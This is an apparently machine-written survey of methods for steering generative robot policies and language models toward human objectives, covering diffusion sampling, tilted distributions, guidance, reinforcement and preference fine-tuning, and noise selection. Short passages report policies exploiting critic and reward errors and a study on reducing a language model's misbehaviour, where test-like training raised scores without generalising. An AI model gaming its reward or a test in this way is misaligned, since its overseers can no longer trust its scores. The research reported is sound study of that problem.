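# Steering generative policies toward human objectives during training, sampling and selection

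## Generative policies and the points at which they can be steered

A generative policy is a model that chooses behaviour by sampling from a learned distribution, given what it observes. In robotics, the observation usually consists of camera images, the positions of the robot's joints and a written instruction. The behaviour is an action chunk, a short sequence of robot commands generated at once. Language models and image generators likewise sample a reply or a picture from a distribution fitted to training examples. Because the output is sampled, the same model can produce different outputs in the same situation. Steering is the general term for influencing which output it produces, so that it better matches what a person wants.

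Most generative robot policies learn by behaviour cloning, the supervised imitation of recorded demonstrations. *Much Ado About Noising* (Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues, 2025) contrasts them with regression policies, which map each observation to one fixed action. A regression policy trained on squared error learns the average of the demonstrators' actions in a given situation, whereas a generative policy learns the distribution of those actions. Many recent systems are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which *Steerable Vision-Language-Action Policies for Embodied Reasoning and Hierarchical Control* (Chen, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) describes as pretrained vision-language models fine-tuned to output robot actions. The base policy is the trained policy before any steering, and it stays frozen if a steering method does not change its weights.

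### Modes

People do the same job in different ways, and a policy that imitates many people learns several of those ways. Each cluster of similar outputs is called a mode. In *Diffusion Policy*, Chi, Xu and colleagues (2023) give an example in which a robot arm pushes a T-shaped block across a table. From one position, the arm can go around the block on the left or the right, but the average of the two routes would run into the block. The diffusion policy learned both routes and followed one of them in each run.

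Wang, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Uncloning*, attribute modes to the pooling of demonstrations from different operators, scenes and set-ups in large datasets. Their example is a robot that hands a knife to a person. In some demonstrations the robot offers the handle first and in others the blade, and a policy trained on the whole set learns both. Because both complete the handover, the imitation objective does not favour the safe one, and the policy will offer the blade about as often as it is offered in the data.

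*MARS Policy* (2026) points out that several valid actions exist only at certain decision points, with long stretches between them where one action is enough. Pan and colleagues sampled repeatedly from flow-matching policies at moments chosen for their ambiguity, including the symmetry axis of the T-block task, and even there found single clusters instead of separate modes. In the T-block task, every sampled path went to the same side. When they replaced each sample with the average of 64 samples, the success rate fell only from 0.97 to 0.95. A larger drop would be likely if the average lay between two incompatible routes. Chi and colleagues used a different kind of policy and a different starting position, so their finding and Pan's can both be true. But a user cannot assume that a policy offers several behaviours, including the wanted one. Sampling repeatedly from the same observation is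 an easy way to check.

### From noise to an action chunk

A diffusion policy learns to remove noise. In training, the network receives a demonstrated action chunk with random noise mixed in and has to predict the noise. To generate a new chunk, the policy starts from pure noise and applies the network K times. Each application is a denoising step, and in the form that Chi and colleagues use it reads

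xₖ₋₁ = α · ( xₖ − γ · ε(o, xₖ, k) + σ · z )

Here xₖ is the chunk with k steps still to go, so x_K is the initial noise and x₀ is the finished output. The observation is o. The network ε estimates the noise that remains in xₖ, and γ sets how much of that estimate the step subtracts. The vector z is fresh Gaussian noise, σ sets its size, and α is a rescaling factor slightly below one. The values of γ, σ and α change with k according to a fixed schedule.

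Flow matching achieves the same result in a slightly different way, which *Two-Stage Post-Training for Flow-Based Embodied Foundation Models* (2026) describes for action chunks. Training blends a noise vector with a demonstrated chunk and teaches the network to predict a velocity, the chunk minus the noise, which points straight from the noise to the chunk. During generation, each step adds the predicted velocity, multiplied by the step size, to the current sample. Generation still takes several steps because an early, mostly noisy sample is compatible with many demonstrations, so the network can only predict an average direction over them. The predicted direction becomes more specific as the sample becomes less noisy.

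The number of steps has fallen. Chi and colleagues trained with 100 steps and ran their real robots with 10, with a delay of 0.1 seconds. The VLA in *π0* (2024) also takes 10 steps, and it produces actions in chunks of 50. The model in *ScaleVLA* (2026), which has 552 billion parameters, takes four steps. The robot executes some or all of a chunk, observes the scene again and samples the next chunk, so any steering method has to work for every chunk.

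The randomness in this procedure comes from the initial noise and the fresh noise added at each step. Flow matching adds no fresh noise, and a common variant of diffusion sampling removes it by setting σ to zero. Wagenmaker, Nakamoto and colleagues (2025) point out in *Steering Your Diffusion Policy with Latent Space Reinforcement Learning* that in both cases the initial noise and the observation together determine the action. The space of noise vectors then divides into regions, and every vector in a region leads to the same mode.

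### Generating token by token

Other policies write their actions the way a language model writes text, one discrete symbol (token) after another. If z₁ to z_N are the tokens of a chunk, the policy's distribution is a product:

p(z₁, …, z_N | o) = p(z₁ | o) · p(z₂ | z₁, o) · … · p(z_N | z₁, …, z_N₋₁, o)

Each factor is the probability of the next token given the observation and the tokens already written. Partway through sampling, the early tokens are fixed and influence the ones still to be generated. There is no initial noise vector to choose and no rough version of the whole chunk to adjust.

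How much the first tokens determine the rest of an output depends on how the output is encoded. Chan and Kao (2026), in *Steering Autoregressive Vision-Language-Action Policies via Action Token Intervention*, worked with π0-FAST, a VLA that converts a chunk of joint velocities into frequency components and orders them from slow to fast. Its first tokens therefore encode the broad direction of the movement, and its later tokens encode the fine corrections. Each chunk took between 8 and 36 tokens. Text isn't ordered from broad to fine in this way, though the opening words of a reply also limit what can follow.

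### Able to do it, but doing something else

A policy may be able to do what the user wants and yet do something else. Chan and Kao set four blocks around a bowl and told π0-FAST which one to put in it. On two of the commands, the robot took the wrong block every time. They then replaced fewer than a quarter of its action tokens with tokens that moved the arm toward the right block, and the policy completed both tasks in every trial, which shows that it already had the skill to grasp those blocks.

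The cause is often a habit tied to the scene. In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested VLAs on a feasible task in a scene where they had been trained on a different one. Averaged over three models, the robot touched the right object in 39% of trials and completed the task in 20%. When the researchers removed the object used in the trained task and kept the instructions the same, those rates rose to 64% and 40%. Some of this gain may have come from the emptier scene being easier to move in, rather than from a better choice of object. Even then, 60% of trials failed. Many of these failures reflect an inability to do the task, which cannot be fixed by selecting among existing behaviours.

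More detailed instructions are an unreliable remedy. *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) finds that current VLAs do not reliably follow instructions about how to do a task ("grasp the carrot by its green end"), as distinct from instructions about what to do ("put the carrot on the plate"). The study collected 390 failed attempts by three general-purpose VLAs and reran each from the same starting position. A plain retry with new random noise rescued 28% of them. With the old noise kept, a written correction that addressed the particular failure rescued 13%, and a correction with its advice reversed rescued 12%, so the content of the correction made almost no difference.

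Park and colleagues suspect that the training data is the cause, because a single sentence usually covers a whole episode. Chen and colleagues similarly observe that robot datasets contain far more behaviour than their labels describe. A policy can therefore learn movements that the user has no working command for. The methods in the following sections give the user other ways to request them.

### Alignment and validity

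A policy's behaviour should be judged separately on alignment, which is how closely it matches what the user asked for, and validity, which is whether it still works, with no collision, dropped object or broken output. In *Inference-Time Policy Steering through Human Interactions*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) measured both in a toy kitchen, where a diffusion policy had learned from 120 demonstrations to put a bowl in a microwave or in a sink. They counted a run as invalid if the robot fumbled a skill or attempted steps in an impossible order, such as putting the bowl in the microwave before opening the door.

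Without steering, the policy's behaviour was valid in 90% of runs and matched the user's intention in 38%. The breakdown is more informative than either total:

| Unsteered kitchen policy | Valid | Invalid |
|---|---|---|
| What the user wanted | 34% | 4% |
| Something else | 56% | 6% |

Steering targets the 56% in the lower left, which are competent actions that serve the wrong purpose. The aim is to move them into the cell above while keeping them competent. A single success rate doesn't show whether that has happened. The same study compared six ways of sampling, which a later section covers. The line between the two properties also depends on which requirements someone has written down. Handing over a knife blade first passes any test of whether the knife changed hands, and fails only if the test includes the knife's orientation.

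### Writing a wish as a distance

Steering by calculation requires a numerical measure of how well an output meets the human's objective. Wang, Wang and colleagues use a distance ξ, where lower is better, and define it for three kinds of input. In each case, the trajectory x consists of three-dimensional positions s₁ to s_T.

With a **clicked point**, the user selects a pixel in the camera image and a depth sensor converts it into a position g. The distance is the mean over the trajectory:

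ξ(x) = (1/T) · Σ ‖sₜ − g‖

With a **sketched path**, the user draws a line, which the system resamples into T positions g₁ to g_T. The distance adds up the gaps, step by step:

ξ(x) = Σ ‖sₜ − gₜ‖

With a **physical correction**, the user moves the arm by hand through the first k steps. The distance is zero if the trajectory's first k steps match the user's movement exactly and infinite otherwise. In practice, the system overwrites those steps with the user's movement, and the policy generates the rest.

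These formulas reward some behaviour that the user may not have intended. The point distance is a mean over the whole trajectory, so an arm that moves quickly to the object and stays there gets a better value than one that arrives at the last moment. If three successive positions lie 20, 10 and 0 centimetres from the point, ξ is 10 centimetres, but if they lie 20, 0 and 0 centimetres away, ξ is 6.7 centimetres. The sketch distance pairs positions in order, so it fixes the timing as well as the shape. Neither distance has a term for obstacles, so if a sketch is drawn through a wall, the path with the best value also goes through the wall. The correction is all or nothing, so gradient-based methods cannot use it.

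Such a number can come from sources other than distances. *VG-Steer* (2026) lists learned value models, learned models of the robot's dynamics and hand-written spatial rules among the signals that other researchers have used. From here on, I will call any such number a score, r(x), where higher is better. A distance ξ can be turned into a score by changing its sign, so r = −ξ.

### The tilted distribution

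A score alone is a poor target. The output with the highest score may be one that the policy would never produce, and it may not work. Most steering methods aim, openly or in effect, at a compromise between the score and the base policy's distribution p(x):

p_λ(x) = p(x) · exp(λ r(x)) / Z

This is the tilted distribution. It multiplies each output's base probability by exp(λ r(x)), and dividing by Z, the average of this factor over the base policy's samples, makes the probabilities add up to one. The weight λ controls how strongly the score affects the distribution. According to Lu (2026), in *A Mathematical Introduction to Diffusion Models*, setting λ to zero leaves the base distribution unchanged, small values keep most of its variety, and large values concentrate the samples on high scores, at the risk of collapse onto a few outputs. The next section proves that the same distribution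 is also the exact optimum of training that rewards the score and penalises distance from the base policy.

The formula is easiest to read as a rule about odds. If one output scores a point higher than another, tilting multiplies the odds in its favour by e^λ. Suppose a policy reaches for the left bowl 90% of the time and the user wants the right one. Let the right bowl score 1 and the left 0. Then

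P(right) = 0.1 e^λ / (0.1 e^λ + 0.9)

At λ = 0 the robot takes the right bowl 10% of the time. At λ = 2.2 the factor e^λ is about 9, which cancels the original nine-to-one odds against the right bowl and makes the two bowls about equally likely. At λ = 4 the robot takes the right bowl 86% of the time. A policy that originally took the right bowl only once in a thousand runs would reach just 5% at λ = 4, and one that never took it would stay at zero however large λ became, because tilting multiplies the original probability, which is zero.

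Tilting doesn't change the proportions of outcomes within each bowl. If the policy drops the right bowl in one attempt out of five, it will keep doing so, because the score doesn't depend on drops. If it completes 95% of its reaches to the left and 80% of those to the right, about 94% of all runs are valid before steering, but only 82% are valid at λ = 4. Validity falls even with perfect sampling, because the user asked for the reach that the policy does less well.

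The effect of λ also depends on the scale of the score. Suppose the user clicks on the right bowl, and trajectories to the right bowl average 0.1 metres from that point while those to the left bowl average 0.3 metres. The difference in score is then 0.2 instead of 1. A λ of 4 raises the probability of the right bowl only from 10% to 20%, and reaching 86% requires a λ of 20. Wang, Wang and colleagues write their target as p(x) · exp(−ξ(x)), which is the tilted distribution with λ = 1, so the strength of the tilt depends on whether ξ is in metres or centimetres. The scale does not matter for a physical correction, because exp(−ξ) is one for trajectories that begin with the user's movement and zero for all others. The result is the base policy's own distribution over trajectories that begin with that movement.

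### Where a method can intervene

The tilted distribution describes finished outputs but, as *Best-of-N Guidance for Test-time Diffusion Alignment* (2026) notes for image models, does not specify how a sampler should change the steps that lead to them. Methods differ in when they intervene. *ε̃* (2026) divides runtime methods for robot policies into those that select the initial noise, those that guide the intermediate denoising and those that select among final actions. Steering can also happen earlier, during training, or later, through editing.

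The type of policy limits which steering methods can be used. Ranking and editing need only finished outputs, so they work with any generative policy, including one that generates tokens. Choosing the noise and guiding the denoising require a diffusion or flow-matching model, and guidance also needs several denoising steps. *Safe Real-Time Policy Steering* (2026) deals with policies that produce the whole chunk in a single pass, where the noise is the natural place to intervene before the output appears. Full access to the network allows further methods. *SteerAct* (2026), for instance, edits a feature in the model's hidden states while it runs.

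In practice, access often determines where a policy can be steered, because the owner of a commercial policy may provide only its outputs. Wagenmaker and colleagues' method requires only the ability to set the noise and observe the resulting action, so it could work on a policy whose weights are private.

| Entry point | What it changes | Access to the policy it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The weights, and with them every later sample | The weights, and the means to update them |
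| Initial noise | The random vector from which denoising starts | Control of that vector and sight of the resulting action |
| Denoising steps | The half-formed output, at each step | The sampling loop and its intermediate outputs; for most methods, a score with a usable gradient |
| Ranking | Which of N finished candidates goes ahead | Finished outputs only |
| Editing | The finished output itself | Finished outputs, and a way to let the policy continue from the edited state |

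## Training: building the objective into the weights

Training builds a person's objective into the policy's weights before the robot is deployed. A developer can label the training data so that users can later ask for a labelled behaviour, reward the policy for good outcomes, or have people choose between the policy's attempts. Each of these methods requires data and computation in advance, but the trained policy usually needs little or no extra computation when it acts.

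### Commands at several levels of detail

Conditioning means giving the policy an extra input, c, that describes the behaviour in each training example. The policy then learns a distribution p(x | c) for each description, and the user steers by choosing c. An ordinary VLA is already conditioned on a written instruction, but that instruction usually specifies only the task.

Chen and colleagues wrote new descriptions for existing recordings instead of collecting more. Vision models located the objects and the gripper in each video, and a language model divided the episodes into subtasks and rewrote each subtask as several commands. A command might name a subtask ("reach for the carrot") or a movement ("move left"), or give the pixel coordinates of an object or a path for the gripper. This expanded 38,000 task labels into nearly two million commands. During training, a randomly chosen command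 replaced the usual label for each frame, but the behaviour cloning was otherwise unchanged.

When a person watched the robot and changed these commands as needed, at most once every two seconds, the robot's success rate came close to 100%. Restricting the person to any one kind of command still gave better results than the task instruction alone. Pixel locations worked best for objects whose names the policy didn't know, and movement commands worked best for tasks about spatial relations. The near-100% success rate depends on a person who understands the scene and corrects the robot as it works, so it is an upper limit for a robot working unattended.

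Labels can also describe how well someone did a task. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) trained a VLA on episodes labelled with their length, a quality rating from 1 to 5 and a marker for segments that contain a mistake. Some examples also included a picture of how the scene should look a moment later. Training left out each of these inputs at random, so the user can supply any combination. The labels allow training on clumsy or failed attempts, because the policy learns to associate them with low ratings. At run time, the user asks for a fast, high-quality episode without mistakes.

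### Conditioning on advantage

Quality ratings for whole episodes are coarse, since a good episode can contain a bad grasp. The advantage of an action is a finer measure: it is the difference between the result of taking that action and the result expected from the same situation beforehand. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π*0.6*, trained a VLA on it with a method called RECAP:

1. The robot attempts the task, and a person marks each attempt as a success or a failure. In some attempts, an operator takes over to correct a mistake.
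2. A second network, the value function, learns to predict how many steps remain until success. Failed attempts receive a large penalty.
3. The value function estimates the advantage of each recorded action. If it predicts 100 remaining steps before a ten-step movement and 80 afterwards, the movement saved 20 steps at a cost of 10, so its advantage is +10.
4. The VLA trains on all the recordings, with the words "Advantage: positive" added to the input for actions above a threshold and "Advantage: negative" for the rest. Human corrections always count as positive.
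5. At run time, the input always says that the advantage is positive.

For folding T-shirts and shorts, Amin and colleagues collected 300 attempts in each of two rounds, and the number of successful folds per hour rose by 50%. For assembling cardboard boxes, they collected 600 unaided attempts and 360 corrected ones per round. Output per hour fell after the first round but reached twice its starting level after the second. On espresso making and a harder laundry task, output more than doubled and failures fell by about half, compared with the same model fine-tuned on demonstrations. These gains are some of the strongest evidence for steering through training because they came on real robots doing tasks that take minutes.

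### Classifier-free guidance

Conditioning by itself can only reproduce the behaviour that goes with a label. Classifier-free guidance strengthens the label's effect. During training, the developer removes the label from a fraction of the examples (10% in the procedure of Frans, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Guidance Is a Controllable Policy Improvement Operator*), so that one network learns both p(x | c) and the unlabelled distribution p(x). At each denoising step, the sampler runs the network with and without the label and combines the two predicted velocities:

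v = v(x, o, ∅) + w · [ v(x, o, c) − v(x, o, ∅) ]

The symbol ∅ stands for a missing label, and w is the guidance weight. At w = 0 the label has no effect, and at w = 1 the policy samples from p(x | c). Above 1, the sample moves further along the direction from unlabelled to labelled behaviour. Running the network twice increases the computation in each step.

The corresponding distribution over finished outputs is

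p(x) · ( p(x | c) / p(x) )^w / Z

By Bayes' rule, the ratio p(x | c) / p(x) is proportional to p(c | x), the probability that output x has label c. The distribution is therefore proportional to p(x) · exp(w · log p(c | x)), which is the tilted distribution from the previous section with log p(c | x) as the score and w as λ. The score comes from the policy itself, whereas the older classifier guidance, as *CFG-Policy* (2026) describes it, uses gradients from a separate classifier.

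In the two-bowl example, suppose the base policy reaches right 10% of the time and, because some labels are wrong, only 80% of the examples labelled "right" go right. At w = 1 the robot goes right 80% of the time. At w = 2 the base probability of going right is multiplied by 8² = 64 and that of going left by (0.2/0.9)², or about 0.05, so after normalization the robot goes right 99% of the time. Guidance can thus compensate for noisy labels. This calculation assumes that the sampler reaches the stated distribution exactly, but combining velocities step by step does not guarantee that, as a later section explains.

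Frans and colleagues used advantage as the label and found that raising w improved performance up to a point, beyond which performance broke down. They could find that point by testing one trained network, whereas most competing methods need a new training run for each trade-off between reward and staying close to the data. The theory doesn't explain why raising w helped. Their label is positive if the advantage is at least zero, so p(c | x) is either 0 or 1, and raising it to the power w should change nothing. The gain must come from something the formula omits, perhaps the effect of extrapolating between two imperfect predictions.

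Amin and colleagues preferred a stricter threshold for "positive" to a higher weight w. They warn that high weights can push actions to the edge of what the policy has learned and make the robot move aggressively.

### Reinforcement learning and the tilted distribution

In reinforcement learning, the policy acts, receives a reward and updates its weights to make well-rewarded actions more likely. Because the highest-scoring output may not work, many methods subtract a penalty for moving away from the base policy p. If q is the policy in training, the objective is

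J(q) = E_q[ r(x) ] − (1/λ) · KL(q ‖ p)

E_q is the average over samples from q. The KL divergence, which measures how far q has moved from p, is the average under q of log( q(x) / p(x) ). Taking the logarithm of the tilted distribution, p_λ(x) = p(x) · exp(λ r(x)) / Z, and rearranging gives an expression for the reward:

r(x) = (1/λ) · [ log( p_λ(x) / p(x) ) + log Z ]

Putting this into J(q) makes the terms in p(x) cancel:

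J(q) = (1/λ) · [ log Z − KL(q ‖ p_λ) ]

Only the last term depends on q. A KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only if the two distributions are the same, so the best possible q is p_λ.

In the bowl example with λ = 4, the unchanged policy takes the right bowl in 10% of runs, so J = 0.10. A policy that always takes the right bowl earns the full reward of 1 but loses 0.58 to the penalty, so J = 0.42. The tilted policy takes the right bowl in 86% of runs and gives the highest possible J, 0.46.

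For a robot that takes many actions in a row, the advantage of each action replaces r(x), because each action also affects what is possible later. Amin and colleagues and Frans and colleagues both use this version of the result. It means that training and run-time steering can aim at exactly the same distribution, though they differ in how close they get to it and in when someone has to choose λ. The penalty doesn't correct a faulty reward. Liang, Zhang and Yang (2026), in *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*, found that image models exploited the reward in similar ways with and without the penalty, which a later section on proxy scores discusses.

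### Why a denoising chain is hard to train through

The standard way to train on rewards is the policy gradient. It multiplies the gradient of an action's log-probability by the reward that followed, so actions that led to higher rewards become more likely. This requires the action's probability, which is hard to compute for a diffusion policy because it can reach the same action chunk by countless noisy paths, and the calculation would mean summing over all of them. *Fine-tuning Diffusion Policies with Backpropagation Through Diffusion Timesteps* (2025) points out that this rules out applying PPO (proximal policy optimisation), the most common policy-gradient algorithm, directly.

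Another option is to train a critic, a network that predicts the reward of an action, and pass its gradient backwards through every denoising step to the weights. Patil, Nakamoto and colleagues (2026) tried this in *OGPO* and found that the gradient exploded. Each step multiplies the gradient, so it can grow out of control over a whole chain. The critic's gradient can also be wrong to begin with, particularly when the robot touches things. Moving a peg by a millimetre can decide whether it enters a hole, and a smooth network fits such abrupt changes in reward poorly.

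Even with a usable gradient, it is unclear from a reward for the finished output which denoising steps contributed to it. For image generation, Liang and colleagues used a critic that estimates the final reward from the partly denoised image. They compared it with a simpler method that generates several images for one prompt and applies each image's relative score to all of its steps. With a single reward for placing the right objects in the picture, the critic made little difference, and the larger of their two models scored 0.98 with it and 0.96 with the simpler method. When the models had to satisfy three rewards together, the gap on the same measure widened to 0.92 against 0.77. Estimating the contribution of each step therefore seems more valuable when objectives compete.

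### DPPO: each denoising step as a decision

Ren, Lidard and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Policy Policy Optimization*, solved the probability problem by treating every denoising step as an action in its own right. Their method, DPPO, considers the robot's observation o and the current noisy chunk xₖ as the situation, and the slightly cleaner chunk xₖ₋₁ as the decision. Each step adds Gaussian noise of a known size s to a predicted chunk μ(xₖ, o), so its log-probability is easy to calculate:

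log p(xₖ₋₁ | xₖ, o) = −‖xₖ₋₁ − μ(xₖ, o)‖² / (2s²) + constant

Only the finished chunk moves the robot, so the intermediate decisions receive no reward directly. The later reward counts towards all the steps that produced the chunk, with less weight on the noisier ones. PPO applies the update and limits how much it can change the probability of any decision. This limit is measured from the previous version of the policy, not the base policy, so many small updates can still move the policy far from the base.

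To make DPPO workable, Ren and colleagues often trained only the last few denoising steps, for example 10 out of 20, and used a frozen copy of the network for the earlier ones. They also kept the noise above a minimum size because the policy needs it to discover new behaviour. After each round of noise, further denoising pulls the action chunk back toward movements in the demonstrations. As a result, in a test with obstacles, DPPO explored a wide range of paths that resembled the demonstrated ones. A simpler policy that adds Gaussian noise directly to the final action explored less coherently.

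That difference mattered on a real robot. Ren and colleagues trained both kinds of policy entirely in simulation to attach a table leg, first on 50 demonstrations and then with reinforcement learning. The simpler policy succeeded in 88% of simulated runs but failed in every real one, apparently because its movements were jerky. Adding an incentive to stay close to the base policy lowered its success rate to 53% in simulation but raised it to 50% on the real robot. DPPO succeeded in 16 of 20 real attempts. Twenty attempts give only a rough estimate of its success rate, but it clearly did better than the simpler policy without the added incentive.

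DPPO needs a lot of training experience, which Ren and colleagues generated by running many simulations in parallel. Its results also depend on the base policy. When the kitchen demonstrations were incomplete, training did not reach near-perfect performance. Other groups have since adopted the method. For example, *Toward Robust, Contact-aware, and Autonomous Humanoid Loco-manipulation* (2026) applied it to a humanoid robot's motion planner because the diffusion policy alone was not reliable enough.

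Results on large VLAs are less favourable. Amin and colleagues tested a variant of DPPO on their laundry data and found that it was stable only with very small updates and performed far worse than advantage conditioning. However, PPO relies on fresh data from the current policy, and here it had to learn from stored recordings. The result is a reason to avoid PPO when real-robot data must be reused, but it is less relevant to training in simulation.

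### OGPO: practising on the critic

A robot's attempts take time and wear out hardware, whereas denoising costs only computation. Patil and colleagues built OGPO (off-policy generative policy optimisation) around this difference. It stores all past attempts and uses them to train a critic, Q(o, x), which predicts the total future reward if the robot executes chunk x after observing o. OGPO then separates the denoising steps from the robot's environment:

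1. It takes an observation from storage and has the policy generate a group of chunks for it, without moving the robot.
2. The critic scores each finished chunk.
3. OGPO subtracts the group's average score. Scores of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9 become −0.3, −0.1 and +0.4.
4. A PPO update makes the denoising steps behind the above-average chunk more likely and the steps behind the others less likely.

Like DPPO, OGPO needs only the probabilities of the steps for its update, so no gradient has to pass through the critic or along the chain. These probabilities are undefined for a flow-matching policy without fresh noise, so OGPO adds noise during training, with a correction that preserves the distribution of the intermediate samples.

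In simulated tests, the policies started with success rates of at most 50% and had no access to the original demonstrations. DPPO needed about ten times as much practice to match an improved version of OGPO on two of the tasks, precise insertion and a two-arm object transfer.

The weak point is the critic, because the policy learns to exploit its errors. The reward in these tasks subtracted a point for every step before completion, and with basic OGPO, successful runs became shorter while the success rate fluctuated or stopped rising. When the critic worked from camera images, the policy did not improve at all on the insertion task. Patil and colleagues reduced the problem by also training the policy to imitate its own successful attempts. In a further variant, several critics score each chunk, and the policy changes only if they all rate the chunk better than average or all rate it worse.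 This stabilised learning from images and greatly reduced the drop in performance that often occurs when practice begins.

Patil and colleagues acknowledge that generating many chunks for each observation can require too much compute for a large VLA. OGPO's advantage is therefore greatest when the policy is small and robot time is scarce.

### Learning from preferences

Many objectives are hard to write as a reward but easy to recognise. Training on preferences became widespread with language models, where people compare two replies to the same prompt and choose the better one. A reward model then learns scores that predict the choices, usually on the assumption that

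P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp( −[ r(a) − r(b) ] ))

Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty then trains the language model on those scores. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, skips the reward model. It uses the expression for r(x) derived above, with the policy q in place of p_λ. In the difference between two replies, log Z cancels, leaving

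r(a) − r(b) = (1/λ) · [ log( q(a) / p(a) ) − log( q(b) / p(b) ) ]

The language model can then learn directly from the comparisons by adjusting its own probabilities, which it can calculate exactly, token by token. A diffusion policy can't calculate its probabilities exactly, for the reason given above, so versions of DPO for robots have to approximate them.

### PrefPI: one round after another

Preference training usually makes a policy repeat the best of what it already does. Rho, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *PrefPI*, wanted to reach behaviour so rare that it would not appear in a first batch of attempts at all, such as lifting an object far higher than the demonstrators did. Their method combines preferences with classifier-free guidance and repeats four steps:

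1. The current policy makes a batch of attempts, between 30 and 50 in most experiments.
2. The user selects the ones they prefer. In the VLA experiments, this was the top 40%.
3. The policy trains on the selected attempts with a tag in front of the instruction, and on all successful attempts so far without the tag.
4. Classifier-free guidance, with a weight of 5 in the VLA experiments, exaggerates the difference between tagged and untagged behaviour. The guided policy makes the next batch.

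If the preferred attempts carry a cube slightly higher than average, guidance extrapolates, so the next batch carries it even higher. The best attempts in that batch then define a new direction. Rho and colleagues prove that increasing the guidance weight cannot reduce the user's average satisfaction in an idealised version of one round. The proof assumes that the untagged data come from the current policy, but the actual method also includes successes from earlier rounds to preserve variety.

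| Preference | Robot | Attempts judged | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry the cube higher | Real | 150 | Maximum height from 10.7 to 19.8 cm |
| Finish sooner | Real | 150 | Average time from 19.8 to 10.8 seconds |
| Lift the bowl higher | Simulated | 320 | Maximum height up 65% |
| Push the plate further to one side | Simulated | 200 | Distance up 106% |
| Finish sooner, on three tasks | Simulated | 400 per task | Speed up 25–38% |

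The real robot succeeded in more than 90% of attempts in most rounds, though the VLA first needed 100 demonstrations because it could not do the task at all. Three further rounds of lifting added only 0.6 centimetres. In simulation, pushing for the largest changes lowered the success rate by 20 to 30 percentage points, although in most experiments about half of the change occurred while success was still above 90%. The detour experiments ranked simulated attempts by a measured quantity, such as the bowl's height, so those rankings were more consistent than a person's choices might be.

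Rho and colleagues also compared PrefPI with four alternatives on smaller diffusion policies, using equal numbers of preference labels. PrefPI changed the behaviour most on two of three tasks. The third task required a detour while reaching for an object. On that task, fitting a reward model and then applying DPPO produced a larger detour and succeeded more often, while PrefPI's success rate fell to about 30%. The reward-model method used about twice as many attempts in total. Simple imitation of preferred attempts and reinforcement learning over the initial noise (covered in the next section) changed the behaviour little. When the goal was only to improve success at something the policy could already do, simple imitation did slightly better than PrefPI on two of the three tasks.

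The detour failed because the initial policy's detours varied by only about 1% across 250 attempts, which left almost nothing to choose between. To test this explanation, the researchers trained two VLAs on 100 demonstrations each, with the same average lifting height but different ranges. The one trained on heights from 12.5 to 17.5 centimetres reached about 24 centimetres and kept its success rate above 85%. The one trained on heights from 14 to 16 centimetres reached about 20 centimetres, and its success rate fell to roughly 50%. The variety in the base policy therefore limits even a method meant to go beyond that policy.

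### Objectives fixed in advance

A trained policy can respond only to the inputs it has learned. Classifier-free guidance lets the user adjust how strongly a label applies, but a preference without a label requires new training. In the PrefPI experiments, each preference required its own judged attempts and several rounds of fine-tuning. A user who wants the cube carried high one day and fast the next needs two trained policies, or one that has learned labels for both. With a reward and a KL penalty, changing λ also requires retraining. For preferences that change often, the same attempts might be more useful for training a verifier to rank the policy's outputs, as discussed in the section on costs.

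Broad labelling postpones this problem. Chen and colleagues' commands specify movements and pixel positions, which are components of many tasks, so they can be combined into requests that nobody planned for. Quality labels such as Ai and colleagues' are less flexible, because someone has to decide beforehand what counts as good.

### Lost skills and lost variety

Fine-tuning for one objective changes weights that other tasks also use, so earlier skills can deteriorate, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Amin and colleagues started each round from the pretrained model rather than the latest version because they found that this helped prevent drift. Rho and colleagues kept training on earlier successes and updated only 14% of their VLA's parameters. Both groups measured performance on the task they were training, so their results provide little evidence about the policy's other skills.

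A policy can lose variety even when it keeps its skill. *CFG-Policy* observes that diffusion policies can become less diverse as reinforcement learning draws them toward high-reward behaviour, which leaves fewer behaviours to choose from when steering them later. However, Patil and colleagues found that OGPO kept variation in directions that did not affect the critic's score and narrowed the policy where the task required precision.

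### Training that stays narrow

Success on the training cases may not carry over to others. Amin and colleagues used RECAP to stop a robot from folding a T-shirt with its collar facing down, and after two rounds of 600 attempts it succeeded 97% of the time. Every test used the same orange shirt, laid flat in the same starting position. The result shows that training can remove a specific fault, but not that the robot would fold other shirts correctly. Success in simulation can also fail to carry over to hardware, where the success rate of Ren and colleagues' simpler policy fell from 88% to zero.

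Language models have the same problem with broader objectives. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce misbehaviour in older versions of Claude, Anthropic's language model. Training on cases that resembled a test of fictional dilemmas improved the model's score on that test but not its results in separate audits. Training it to advise people on ethical dilemmas, a rather different task, cut its misbehaviour on the test to about zero. Training on documents about the principles it should follow, and on stories about AI systems behaving well, also helped. Examples that convey the reasons for a behaviour may therefore generalise better than examples of the behaviour alone. It is unclear whether this holds for robot policies, since a demonstrated movement contains no explanation. In either field, a developer can detect narrow learning only by testing the policy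 in situations unlike the training cases.

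## Initialisation: choosing the starting noise

A policy that can already produce the wanted behaviour may not need new weights. The user can keep it frozen and choose the random vector from which it starts denoising. With a deterministic sampler (flow matching, or diffusion with σ set to zero), that vector z and the observation o fully determine the finished chunk x:

x = F(o, z)

F stands for the whole run of denoising steps. Ordinary sampling draws a new z from a Gaussian distribution for every chunk. If the sampler adds fresh noise at each step, the same z can lead to different chunks, so choosing z gives less control.

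In principle, choosing the noise can produce the tilted distribution exactly. If the system draws z with probability proportional to its usual Gaussian density times exp(λ r(F(o, z))), the resulting chunks follow p(x) · exp(λ r(x)) / Z, because all noise vectors that produce the same chunk x are reweighted by the same factor, exp(λ r(x)). Suitable vectors are hard to find because we can't tell from looking at one whether the robot will reach for the left bowl or the right one. The methods below are ordered by how much effort they take to find suitable noise, from copying the user's sketch to training a second network.

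### Starting from a noised copy of the user's input

The cheapest method mixes noise into something the user has provided, such as a sketched path or a joystick command. If y is that input, written as an action chunk, the sampler starts from

xₜ = t · y + (1 − t) · z

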